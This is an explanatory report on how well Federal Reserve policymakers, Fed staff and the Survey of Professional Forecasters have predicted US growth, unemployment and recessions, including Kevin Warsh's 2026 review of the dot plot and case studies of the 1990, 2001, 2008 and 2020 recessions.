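The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its note on the fan charts that the risks may not be symmetric, and it directs readers to the participants' risk judgments. But those judgments show only which way the risks lean, so readers can't use them to redraw the curve. The result also depends on which years the error table covers. The 20-year window in the June 2025 edition includes both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. When the crisis years drop out of the window, the typical error will probably shrink, even if the economy is no safer.

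### The staff forecast

The Federal Reserve Board's economists make a separate forecast before each of the committee's eight regular meetings a year. Economists call it the Greenbook, or the Tealbook since 2010, after the colour of its cover. Policymakers receive it before they meet but don't have to agree with it.

The Federal Reserve's staff combine statistical models with their own judgment to produce one forecast, which assumes a single path for interest rates. Its growth, unemployment and inflation figures are therefore meant to be consistent with one another, while the policymakers' medians may not be. The staff also forecast quarter by quarter, so a recession they forecast would appear as falling GDP in particular quarters. They add alternative scenarios, which can include a recession even when the main forecast does not.

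The Fed publishes the full staff forecast only after about five years. At the end of 2026, outsiders can read the forecasts from the start of the pandemic but not those for the war with Iran. The minutes of each meeting, which come out three weeks later, summarise the staff's outlook with few numbers. Researchers use the old forecasts to test how accurate the Fed has been, but the policymakers' projections are the only detailed figures from inside the Fed that can inform a current estimate of recession risk.

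### Warsh's review

The future of those projections is in doubt. Kevin Warsh submitted none at the June 2026 meeting, his first as chair, which left 18 sets instead of 19. He encouraged his colleagues to continue submitting theirs but said he had "refrained from offering any projections of my own" because of his long-held views on the SEP, "at least as it is currently structured."

Warsh also announced a task force of Fed staff and outside experts to review how the Fed communicates. The review covers the "dot plot", a chart in the SEP that the Fed has published since 2012 and that shows each participant's preferred interest rate as an anonymous dot. Warsh said he "wouldn't be surprised" if a new framework were in place by the end of the year. In September and December the Fed still collected projections in the existing form, again from 18 participants.

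*Talk less, smile more* (Campbell, 2026) described the possible changes as a major shift for an institution that has treated transparency as a guiding principle for decades. Much of the dispute is about interest rates. Warsh has long argued that publishing a rate path ties policymakers to it when the data change. *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) similarly argues that officials who have forecast a rate decision have an incentive to vote for it even after newer data have discredited the forecast. *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026) also sides with Warsh, arguing that the Fed has forecast badly for some time and that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth.

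The 2026 projections are some evidence that policymakers don't feel bound by their earlier projections. The median for the federal funds rate at the end of the year rose from 3.4 percent in March to 4.1 percent in September, equivalent to nearly three quarter-point increases. In June Warsh said that his colleagues did not feel bound by their projections. The change in the median doesn't rule out, though, that having made projections left some individuals slower to change their votes.

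Critics also say that the projections are inaccurate. Steil and Schuster write that the Fed's inflation forecasts have been consistently worse than the private sector's. They also found that the median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to 2 percent, the Fed's target. In their view, these projections reflect what policymakers want and provide very little information about what will happen.

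That convergence follows partly from the instructions, since a participant who assumes the best available policy and no further shocks will naturally expect inflation to return to target. The later years of the inflation and unemployment projections are therefore little use as a warning of recession. In the December projections, the median unemployment rate is 4.2 percent, the same as its longer-run median, at the end of every year from 2027 to 2029. A recession that begins in 2028 is unlikely to appear in medians from 2026.

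Supporters of keeping the projections argue that they help investors and the public understand how policymakers think. According to Saphir, policymakers believe this openness has made monetary policy more effective. The June dots, for example, showed that half of those submitting projections now expected to raise rates, though the Fed had recently been debating when to cut them. A statement from the whole committee could have hidden that split.

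For someone assessing recession risk, the dots matter less than the unemployment projections and the answers about risk. The Fed could drop the dots and keep the rest, but readers would then lose the interest-rate assumptions on which the other projections depend. It could instead publish each participant's full set of answers under an anonymous number, as the Philadelphia Fed does for its survey. Readers could then see which combinations of growth, unemployment and interest rates policymakers expect. To publish a recession probability, the Fed would also have to ask its policymakers for one.

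## Is the Fed more accurate than private forecasters on growth and unemployment?

The Fed and private forecasters have predicted growth and unemployment about equally well since the mid-1990s. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Federal Reserve Board's staff had useful information about growth that private forecasters lacked, but most of that advantage later disappeared. The staff still forecast the current quarter slightly better, probably because they finish their forecasts later than the Philadelphia Fed's panel. Both groups make their largest errors when recessions begin, usually at the same time.

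### Comparing like with like

Later forecasters have an advantage because they have seen more data. The Philadelphia Fed's panel answers its last survey of the year by mid-November, while the Fed's staff usually finish their last forecast in mid-December. In 2026, BEA made a large upward revision to third-quarter growth between the November survey and the Fed's December meeting. Only the policymakers could take into account this revision, which added about 0.2 percentage point to growth over the four quarters of the year.

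The forecasts must also predict the same quantity. In most surveys, the panel's forecast for next year is an annual average, while the Fed's is for the fourth quarter. If unemployment is 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 percent over the four quarters, the annual average is 4.5 percent but the fourth-quarter rate is 4.8 percent. Annual averages are easier to predict because some of the quarterly noise cancels out and the midpoint of the year is over four months closer than that of the fourth quarter.

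*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) reports errors for forecasts of next year's unemployment made in the second quarter. The RMSE was 1.02 percentage points for the panel's annual-average forecasts and 1.22 for the Fed staff's fourth-quarter forecasts. Because the two figures measure different things, Reifschneider and Tulip left the panel's out of their averages.

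The choice of outcome data matters even more for growth. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, measured the panel's errors from 1985 to 2007 against several versions of GDP. When BEA's first estimates were replaced with the figures available in 2010, the RMSE rose from 1.40 to 1.92 points for the current quarter and from 1.78 to 2.18 four quarters ahead. But Stark found that revisions rarely changed whether the panel beat a rival method. Unemployment figures barely change after publication, so the choice of data matters little for them.

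Economists disagree about which version of GDP to judge forecasts against. Early figures are closest to what forecasters were trying to predict, but they leave out source data that take years to arrive. Later figures include those data but also reflect changes in definition that no forecaster could have anticipated, such as BEA's decision to count software as investment. Reifschneider and Tulip use later figures and adjust them for the main changes in definition.

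RMSE also slightly favours forecasters who give a probability-weighted average over those who, like Fed policymakers, give the most likely outcome. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that unemployment will be 4.2 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will be 6.2 percent. Over many such forecasts, always predicting 4.2 percent gives an RMSE of 0.63 percentage points, while always predicting the average, 4.4 percent, gives 0.60.

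### The staff's early advantage

The best-known evidence of a Fed advantage comes from the economists Christina and David Romer. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, took staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and compared them with three private sources: the survey that the Philadelphia Fed now runs, the monthly Blue Chip survey of business economists, and the forecasting firm Data Resources. They estimated the equation

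private forecaster's error = α + β × (staff forecast − private forecast),

where the error is the actual outcome minus the private forecast. Suppose a private forecaster expects growth of 2 percent, the staff expect 3 percent, and α is zero. If β is 1, the best prediction is the staff's 3 percent. If β is 0, the staff forecast adds nothing and the best prediction is still 2 percent. If β is 0.5, the best prediction is halfway between them.

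For inflation, β was usually close to 1, so someone with both forecasts should have ignored the private one. The published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), also concluded that the Fed knew considerably more about inflation than commercial forecasters did. For growth, the 1996 estimates of β varied more, from well below 1 to well above it. But the staff forecast almost always helped to predict the private forecasters' errors, even for the current quarter. The Romers suggested that the staff had an advantage in estimating current output because the Fed compiles the index of industrial production. They attributed the Fed's general advantage to the much larger resources it devotes to forecasting.

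The Romers tested whether private forecasters could have learned something from the staff, not which group was more accurate. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are independent, β is 0.5 and each could still learn from the other.

D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, extended the comparison to 2001 and also measured accuracy directly. For quarters with more than one staff forecast, they used the one closest to the middle of the quarter, when the panel replies. They compared the staff and panel forecasts with a naive forecast that growth would equal its average up to that point. The RMSEs below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report for quarterly growth at an annual rate.

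| Quarters ahead | Naive, 1974–91 | Staff, 1974–91 | Survey, 1974–91 | Naive, 1992–2001 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Survey, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Even in the earlier period, the staff were not consistently more accurate on growth. Their forecasts were slightly better than the survey's at a year ahead and slightly worse at one quarter ahead. Both did much better than the naive forecast for the current quarter.

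After 1991 everyone's errors shrank because the economy became steadier. But forecasters lost most of their advantage over the naive method, and the Fed staff's forecasts of growth a year ahead were significantly worse than assuming average growth. In a regression similar to the Romers', the staff forecast's coefficient for the current quarter was still substantial, at 0.86 compared with 0.83 in the earlier period, but its coefficient four quarters ahead was negative.

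D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that the Fed lost an insider advantage as it became more open. It began announcing interest rate changes in 1994 and later added statements about the economic outlook. This explanation fits inflation better than growth, since the staff may once have known how much inflation policymakers would tolerate. The later period is also short and includes four straight years of unexpectedly high growth. According to Reifschneider and Tulip's figures, forecasts made early in the previous year underestimated growth by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in every year from 1996 to 1999. A method that did badly in those years may not be bad in general.

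### Errors from 1996 to 2015

Reifschneider and Tulip cover a longer recent period and also include unemployment. They compare Fed policymakers and staff with the panel, Blue Chip, the Congressional Budget Office and the White House. For policymakers, they mainly use the midpoint of the central tendency. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for growth over the four quarters of a year and for unemployment in the fourth quarter. A dash means there was no comparable set of forecasts for the whole period.

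| Forecast | Fed policymakers | Fed staff | Survey | Average of all forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 quarter ahead | – | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Growth, 2 quarters ahead | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| Growth, 1 year ahead | – | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Growth, 6 quarters ahead | 2.02 | 2.06 | – | 2.06 |
| Growth, 2 years ahead | – | 2.24 | – | 2.20 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | – | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
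| Unemployment, 2 quarters ahead | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Unemployment, 1 year ahead | – | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Unemployment, 6 quarters ahead | 1.24 | 1.22 | – | 1.26 |
| Unemployment, 2 years ahead | – | 1.45 | – | 1.49 |

In these figures, policymakers don't improve on the staff forecast, even though they see it before they meet. Their errors are within 0.05 point of the staff's in every row that has both.

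The staff's largest advantage over the survey is 0.12 point, for unemployment a year ahead. Much of it probably comes from forecasting later. These forecasts date from the fourth quarter, when the survey panel replies in mid-November, Blue Chip comes out in early December and the staff finish in mid-December. The later forecasts had smaller errors, at 0.87 for the survey, 0.79 for Blue Chip and 0.75 for the staff. The average error for all forecasters was 0.53 three quarters ahead and 0.80 four quarters ahead, so an extra month of data could reduce the error by almost 0.1 point.

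Reifschneider and Tulip also tested whether the forecasters were equally accurate, using outcomes from 1984 to 2015. In almost 90 percent of the comparisons, the differences were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Unemployment a year ahead was one of the exceptions. Most of the others involved forecasts for the current year, where the staff's later deadline helps most.

Growth forecasts more than a year ahead contain very little information. Annual growth had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in this period, while the typical error at those horizons was about 2 points. Predicting the period's average growth every year would have been more accurate. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but Reifschneider and Tulip cite earlier research by Tulip that found much the same using averages from before the forecasts. Unemployment forecasts stay informative for longer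 because the unemployment rate changes slowly. Its standard deviation was also 1.8 points, but the typical error did not reach that size until about two and a half years ahead.

### The survey against simple benchmarks

Stark also tested whether the panel does better than simple statistical benchmarks. His "no-change" benchmark assumes that growth or unemployment will stay at last quarter's rate. His autoregressions predict each variable from its own past values, using only the data available at the time. For unemployment, one autoregression also includes the latest monthly rates, which the panel has usually seen. Ratios below 1 mean the panel had a smaller RMSE than the benchmark.

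| Quarters ahead | Growth: RMSE (first estimates) | Growth: ratio to no change | Growth: ratio to autoregression | Unemployment: RMSE | Unemployment: ratio to no change | Unemployment: ratio to autoregression with monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
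| 3 | 1.81 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The panel predicts growth much more accurately than the no-change forecast, but that is a weak standard because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. The panel is clearly more accurate than the autoregression only for the current quarter, and they are practically tied from two quarters ahead.

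The panel does better on unemployment. Its errors are 15 to 21 percent smaller than those of the autoregression with monthly data, and the difference is statistically significant at every horizon. This is encouraging for anyone using the survey to judge recession risk, because unemployment usually rises in a recession. But these results cover 1985 to 2007, which included only two short recessions. In Reifschneider and Tulip's period, which includes the 2008 crisis, the panel's error a year ahead was 0.87 percentage point, compared with 0.58 for 1985 to 2007.

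The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* provides newer results. It also includes the underlying forecasts and up to five versions of each outcome, so readers can choose the period and the version to compare forecasts with.

### Why a few bad years dominate

Unemployment forecasts are usually a little too high in expansions and occasionally far too low when a recession arrives. Reifschneider and Tulip's data include each year's average error for forecasts made in the first quarter of the previous year. From 1996 to 2015, forecasters overestimated unemployment in 13 of 20 years, by 0.6 point on average and by 1.4 points at most, for 2014. They underestimated it in the other seven years, by 1.3 points on average and by almost 4.5 points for 2009.

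The average of all 20 errors is 0.06 point, so by that measure the forecasts were almost unbiased. But they were too pessimistic in most years and far too optimistic in one.

The error for 2009 alone accounts for 60 percent of the sum of squared errors for unemployment, and 2008 and 2009 together account for 72 percent. Removing a few years changes the result drastically:

| Years included | RMSE for unemployment | RMSE for growth |
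|---|---|---|
| All 20 years, 1996–2015 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
| Without 2009 | 0.83 | 1.99 |
| Without 2008 and 2009 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Without 2001, 2008 and 2009 | 0.67 | 1.45 |

Errors in growth forecasts are less one-sided, partly because forecasters also missed the boom of the late 1990s, but the largest errors still occur in recessions. In 2022, economists at the French bank BNP Paribas examined growth forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the panel tended to underestimate the depth of recessions. Its errors in those periods were smaller when the forecasts were made closer to the quarter in question.

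Forecasts of unemployment in late 2026 were off by the usual small amount. In the first quarter, the Philadelphia Fed's panel expected a rate of 4.5 percent in the fourth quarter, and in March the median Fed policymaker expected 4.4 percent. The panel kept its forecast at 4.5 percent in the second quarter and lowered it in the third. By December, policymakers put the rate at 4.1 percent, so both groups had been too pessimistic by similar amounts.

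Reifschneider and Tulip suggest that the asymmetry may depend on the starting point. When unemployment has been between 4 and 5 percent for a long time, it often jumps in a recession, but they observed that it almost never fell noticeably below 4. It has since done so, averaging 3.6 percent in late 2022, but that drop is small compared with the jumps in recessions. An unemployment rate of 4.1 percent therefore leaves much more room for a large error upward than downward. But their statistical tests covered only 20 years of closely related errors and could not rule out that the asymmetry was due to chance.

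The pandemic had a similar effect on the averages. In the Fed's June 2025 error table, which covers 2005 to 2024, the typical error for current-year unemployment is 0.9 point, up from 0.39 for 1996 to 2015. Both periods include the 2008 crisis, so the pandemic probably accounts for most of the increase. A single miss of 3.6 points, combined with 19 years with a typical error of 0.39 point, gives a root mean square error of about 0.9. The error for next year's growth fell from 2.1 to 1.8 points, since most of the collapse in 2020 had reversed by the end of the year.

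Quarterly growth figures have no such protection. If 99 forecasts have an RMSE of 2 points and the hundredth misses by 30 points, roughly the annual rate at which GDP fell in the spring of 2020, the RMSE for all 100 is 3.6. A ranking that included that quarter would mostly show who happened to have the smallest error in it. The rankings from the Romers, D'Agostino and Whelan, Stark, and Reifschneider and Tulip all end before the pandemic, and the Fed's newer table combines the forecasters instead of ranking them.

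### Which differences matter for recession risk

The gap between the staff's errors and the panel's has little effect on an estimate of recession risk. Suppose a forecaster expects unemployment of 4.2 percent a year from now, and a reader wants the chance that it will be at least 4.7 percent. A normal curve is only a rough guide to unemployment, but it shows how much the choice of error matters:

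| Past errors used | RMSE one year ahead | Chance of 4.7 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff, 1996–2015 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Survey, 1996–2015 | 0.87 | 28% |
| All forecasters, 1996–2015 | 0.80 | 27% |
| All forecasters, 1988–2007 | 0.53 | 17% |

Switching from the Fed staff's forecasts to the Survey of Professional Forecasters changes the answer by 3 percentage points, while switching to a period that ends before the worst of the 2008 crisis changes it by about 10. The reader's view of how often such crises happen therefore matters much more than the choice between the Fed and private forecasters.

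Small disagreements between the two sources also mean little. In the third quarter of 2026, the panel's and policymakers' unemployment forecasts for the second half of 2027 differed by 0.2 percentage points, less than a fifth of the typical error at that horizon. A newer forecast deserves more weight than an older one, whoever made it, because errors grow quickly with the horizon.

Agreement between the Fed and the panel is not strong evidence that their forecasts are right, because forecasters tend to make similar errors. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the correlation between different forecasters' errors was typically between 0.85 and 0.98. If two forecasts each have an RMSE of 0.80 percentage point and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging them lowers the RMSE only to 0.79, compared with 0.57 if their errors were independent.

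Recognising a severe recession early would improve a forecaster's measured accuracy far more than being slightly better every year. In the 20 years of unemployment forecasts above, cutting the error by a tenth in every year except 2009 would have lowered the RMSE from 1.28 to 1.23, while halving the 2009 error alone would have lowered it to 0.95.

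## Did either source see the recessions of 1990, 2001, 2008 and 2020 coming?

Neither the Philadelphia Fed's panel nor the Fed's policymakers forecast any of the last four US recessions before it began. Their main forecasts showed continued growth each time. The panel's probability estimates were somewhat better. The estimated risk of a quarter of negative growth was well above the historical rate before the recessions of 1990 and 2001 and close to 50 percent soon after the 2007–09 recession began, but it gave no warning in February 2020.

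### The recession of 1990–91

The economy peaked in July 1990. A year earlier the survey still belonged to the American Statistical Association and the NBER, and only 17 forecasters took part. Zarnowitz (1989), in *Second quarter 1989*, reported that they expected a slowdown. Their median growth forecasts through the second quarter of 1990 were all between 1.1 and 2.2 percent, and only two of the 17 expected output to fall for two quarters in a row. On average, they put the risk of a decline at 14 percent for the second quarter of 1989 and at 28 percent, more than twice the historical rate, for the second quarter of 1990.

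The next table shows the panel's forecasts from December 1989, as reported in Zarnowitz (1989), *Economic outlook survey*. The last column gives BEA's current growth figures for GDP. The panel was forecasting GNP, but the two moved closely together.

| Quarter | Median growth forecast (annual rate, percent) | Average risk of a decline (percent) | Actual growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989:Q4 | 1.0 | 25 | 0.8 |
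| 1990:Q1 | 1.8 | 30 | 4.4 |
| 1990:Q2 | 1.4 | 26 | 1.5 |
| 1990:Q3 | 2.4 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 1990:Q4 | 2.5 | 16 | −3.6 |

The panel misjudged which half of 1990 was riskier. It saw the most risk in the quarter when growth turned out to be strongest and the least in the quarter when output fell. Zarnowitz noted that the average risks of 25 to 30 percent were fairly high by past standards, so a reader who ignored the timing would have had some warning. The median forecasts gave no warning, and the panel expected unemployment of 5.6 percent at the end of the year, when the actual rate was 6.1 percent.

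Other forecasters took much the same view. At a Chicago Fed symposium in late 1989, the median forecast for growth in 1990 was 1.7 percent, and at most two forecasts included a recession. In February 1990 most Fed policymakers projected growth of 1¾ to 2 percent over the year and unemployment of 5½ to 5¾ percent. In July, the month of the peak, they lowered only the bottom of the growth range, to 1½ percent. Output grew by less than 1 percent over the year.

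Private forecasters recognised the 1990 recession about four months after the peak, but underestimated the initial fall in output. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and oil prices jumped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Recession Here but Won’t Last Long, Forecasters Say*, 45 percent of NABE's forecasters thought just after the invasion that a recession had begun or was imminent. By November only 15 percent still expected to avoid one. The forecasters expected a mild recession that would end in the first quarter of 1991, and the NBER later dated the trough to March. Participants in the Chicago Fed's next symposium expected output to fall at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter of 1990, less than half the decline in BEA's current figures.

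### The recession of 2001

Forecasts from early 2000, about a year before the March 2001 peak, were much too optimistic. Reifschneider and Tulip's data imply that the average forecaster overestimated growth over 2001 by about 3 percentage points and underestimated year-end unemployment by a little more than 1 point.

Of the four recessions, the anxious index gave the clearest advance warning of the one in 2001. Its reading of 32 percent in February 2001 was about two and a half times the historical rate for a negative quarter, but the average forecaster still considered growth about twice as likely as a decline. The index has also reached similar levels without a recession following, as in 2022 and 2023.

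The Fed's policymakers were more optimistic than that reading suggests. In the same month, most of them projected growth of 2 to 2½ percent over 2001 and unemployment of about 4½ percent at the end of the year. BEA's current figures show growth of only about 0.2 percent, and unemployment averaged 5.5 percent in the fourth quarter.

The February index is hard to score because it measured the risk of a fall in GDP in the second quarter, and BEA's current figures show GDP rising in that quarter but falling in the first and third. BEA initially reported growth of 2 percent for the first quarter, so forecasters could not have known about that decline for some time. The panel's median showed a fall in GDP only in the November 2001 survey, after the attacks of September 11. The recession ended that month, and BEA now shows growth for the fourth quarter.

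### The recession of 2007–09

In early 2007, about a year before the December 2007 peak, the main public and private forecasts all showed a steady expansion. Gavin (2007), in *Economic Forecasts*, compared projections by the Fed, the White House and two private surveys. All four put growth between 2.7 and 3.1 percent in both 2007 and 2008. The Philadelphia Fed's panel expected 3.0 percent for 2008, and the Fed's policymakers expected 2.9 percent.

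The panel cut its growth forecasts only slightly during 2007. Survey text reposted on the blog *Economic forecasting* (2008) shows it lowering its forecast for late 2007 and early 2008 by 0.2 point, to an average of 2.7 percent. The panel also expected unemployment of 4.7 percent in 2008. In November, a month before the peak, it still expected growth of 2.2 percent in the first quarter of 2008 and 2.3 percent in the second, according to *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*.

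The Fed's 17 policymakers submitted projections at the end of October 2007, which the Fed has since released individually. The median projection for growth in 2008 was 2.2 percent, and the lowest was 1.6 percent. The highest projection for unemployment in any year through 2010 was 5.0 percent. Thirteen policymakers said the risks to growth were weighted to the downside, but even the most pessimistic projected only an ordinary slowdown.

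Here is how the projections changed over the following year. The Fed did not yet publish medians, so the table gives the central tendency.

| Meeting | Growth over 2008 (percent) | Unemployment, end of 2008 (percent) | Unemployment, end of 2009 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 1.8–2.5 | 4.8–4.9 | 4.8–4.9 |
| January 2008 | 1.3–2.0 | 5.2–5.3 | 5.0–5.3 |
| April 2008 | 0.3–1.2 | 5.5–5.7 | 5.2–5.7 |
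| June 2008 | 1.0–1.6 | 5.5–5.7 | 5.3–5.8 |
| October 2008 | 0.0–0.3 | 6.3–6.5 | 7.1–7.6 |
| Outcome | −2.5 | 6.9 | 9.9 |

In January 2008, a month after the peak, all 17 participants expected the economy to grow in the first half of the year, at annual rates between 0.3 and 2.0 percent. In the individual projections the Federal Reserve released, no participant expected unemployment above 5.7 percent in any year.

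By April, six of them expected GDP to fall in the first half of 2008, six expected it to rise and five expected no change, according to figures from the Federal Reserve. All 17 expected growth in the second half, when the financial crisis became acute and GDP fell sharply. The highest forecast for unemployment at the end of 2009 was 6.3 percent, 3.6 points too low.

In June 2008, six months into the recession, policymakers raised their growth projections for the year. BEA was then reporting that GDP had risen in the first quarter, which it has since revised to a decline. Policymakers' projections did not imply a clear contraction until October, when they projected growth of 0.0 to 0.3 percent over the whole year. BEA was reporting growth for the first half, so GDP would have had to fall in the second.

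At each of the October, January and April meetings, 13 of the 17 policymakers said that the risks to growth were weighted to the downside. They kept lowering their projections but still said that the new ones were more likely to be too high than too low. A reader could have taken this as a reason to expect further downward revisions, but the answers did not show how large those would be.

The Federal Reserve Board's staff foresaw weaker growth before most policymakers did. In June 2007 they expected growth of 2.4 or 2.5 percent over 2008. By October they had cut this to 1.6 or 1.7 percent, and only three of the 17 policymakers were as pessimistic. The minutes of the March 2008 meeting, held three months after the business-cycle peak, show that the staff forecast a small contraction in the first half of the year. In April they forecast growth of 0.2 or 0.3 percent for the full year.

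But the staff did not expect a deep recession either. In October 2007 they forecast unemployment of 4.8 or 4.9 percent at the end of 2009, the same as the policymakers' central tendency. In April 2008 they forecast 5.5 or 5.6 percent for the end of 2009, slightly lower than for the end of 2008, because they expected growth to rebound to almost 3 percent in 2009.

The private panel raised its probabilities of a fall in GDP much faster than it cut its median growth forecasts. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reported that in February 2008 the panel put the risk of a fall at 47 percent for the first quarter and 43 percent for the second. Its median growth forecasts were 0.7 and 1.3 percent for those quarters, and 2.8 percent for each of the last two quarters of the year. The survey report said, "The forecasters are not predicting a contraction." But economists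 at the investment banks Goldman Sachs and UBS thought one had already begun.

The panel's estimate of 47 percent was almost four times the historical rate and came almost ten months before the NBER announced the peak. Someone who read only the medians would have missed that warning. The estimate changed little for the rest of the summer. In August the panel put the risk for the fourth quarter at 47 percent and expected growth of 0.7 percent, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See Slower GDP Growth*. GDP fell that quarter at an annual rate of about 8.5 percent.

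The panel's median for the following quarter was too high in four of these six surveys:

| Survey | Quarter forecast | Median growth forecast (annual rate, percent) | Actual growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 2008:Q1 | 2.2 | −1.7 |
| February 2008 | 2008:Q2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| May 2008 | 2008:Q3 | 1.7 | −2.1 |
| August 2008 | 2008:Q4 | 0.7 | −8.5 |
| November 2008 | 2009:Q1 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
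| February 2009 | 2009:Q2 | −1.8 | −0.7 |

The median forecast first turned negative in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In that survey, forecasters estimated that the recession had begun in April and would last 14 months, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*. Their start date was four months later than the NBER's, but their estimate of the recession's length put its end in about June 2009, the month the NBER later chose.

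The NBER announced the December 2007 peak about two weeks after the survey came out. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the committee considered payroll employment the most decisive evidence. Payrolls had fallen every month since the peak, by almost 1.2 million jobs in the first ten months of 2008. GDP was a weaker signal. *GDP and the Economy* put growth at 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2007 and 0.6 percent in the fourth.

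Even after recognising the recession, the panel underestimated how far unemployment would rise. In August 2008 it expected the rate to level off at 6.0 percent in the first three quarters of 2009. Its forecast for the last quarter of 2009 was 7.7 percent in November 2008 and 8.9 percent in February 2009, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). The actual rate was 9.9 percent, with a monthly peak of 10.0 percent in October, so the February forecast, made 14 months into the recession, was still a full point too low.

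In February 2009, 39 of the 43 panellists said their forecasts already included a new fiscal stimulus package, and the average estimate of its size was $806 billion. The panel put the chance of a fall in GDP at 94 percent for the first quarter and 74 percent for the second. GDP fell in both quarters, but the panel's unemployment forecast was still much too low.

The panel recognised the end of the recession much sooner than its beginning. By August 2009 it judged that the recession was over and expected growth of 2.4 percent in the third quarter, according to Haver Analytics' *Forecasters Expect Return Of Positive GDP Growth This Quarter, Slow Thereafter* (2009). The NBER did not announce the June 2009 trough until September 2010.

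### The recession of 2020

The economy peaked in February 2020. About a year earlier, the panel expected growth of 2.0 percent in 2020, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Lower Near-Term Output Growth* (2019). In November 2019, the panel expected growth of 1.9 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and 1.7 percent in each of the next two quarters, *Lower Near-Term Growth* (2019) reported.

The February 2020 survey was more optimistic than the previous one, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

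| Quarter | Median growth forecast (annual rate, percent) | Median unemployment forecast (percent) | Risk of a negative quarter, November 2019 (percent) | Risk of a negative quarter, February 2020 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020:Q1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| 2020:Q2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 14.9 |
| 2020:Q3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.6 | 18.4 |
| 2020:Q4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| 2021:Q1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | – | 25.7 |

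In the month of the peak, the panel lowered its estimate of the risk for every quarter. It also considered early 2021 much riskier than the spring of 2020. In late 2018, the Philadelphia Fed had also reported risks that rose with the horizon, from 5.7 percent for the current quarter to 22.8 percent a year ahead. The higher figures for later quarters therefore seem to reflect general uncertainty about the future rather than a particular danger.

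The Fed's policymakers had a similar outlook. In December 2019 their median projection for 2020 was growth of 2.0 percent and year-end unemployment of 3.5 percent. They published no projections at the meeting of March 15, 2020, when the outlook was changing fastest. The staff gave them two scenarios, one in which the economy began to recover in the second half of the year and one in which a recession lasted into 2021.

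Forecasters understandably missed the 2020 recession, because a virus caused it and the usual economic data could not have shown in 2019 that one was about to spread. Their estimate of a 14.9 percent risk for the second quarter was also close to the historical rate, which is reasonable for forecasters who see no special danger. One severe outcome does not show that the estimate was badly calibrated.

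The excuse is weaker for February. China had locked down the city of Wuhan on January 23, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later, before the panel's deadline. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10 percent chance that the outbreak would close much of the US economy in the spring, making a fall in GDP certain, and had otherwise kept the panel's 14.9 percent. The risk for the second quarter would have been

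0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.149 ≈ 0.234,

or 23 percent. Nobody needed to predict the pandemic to report a higher risk than in November. It is easy to choose 10 percent in hindsight, but the panel's average moved in the opposite direction.

Outside shocks cannot explain why forecasters missed the start of the 1990, 2001 and 2008 recessions, because the shocks came after the economy had peaked. Iraq invaded Kuwait the month after the 1990 peak, the attacks of September 2001 came six months after that year's peak, and Lehman Brothers failed nine months after the peak of December 2007. These shocks do help explain why the declines deepened.

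After the pandemic arrived, the panel forecast the initial collapse accurately. In May 2020 it expected GDP to fall at an annual rate of 32.2 percent in the second quarter, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). BEA's first estimate was a fall of 32.9 percent. When the panel made its forecast, the quarter was almost half over and forecasters had already seen millions of people lose their jobs.

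The panel underestimated how quickly unemployment would fall in 2020. MNI's *Philly Fed's Q2 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) reports that the panel forecast unemployment of 12.9 percent for the third quarter and 11.0 percent for the fourth. The actual rates were 8.8 and 6.8 percent. The panel also gave a 65 percent chance that unemployment would average more than 10 percent in 2020, and it averaged 8.1 percent.

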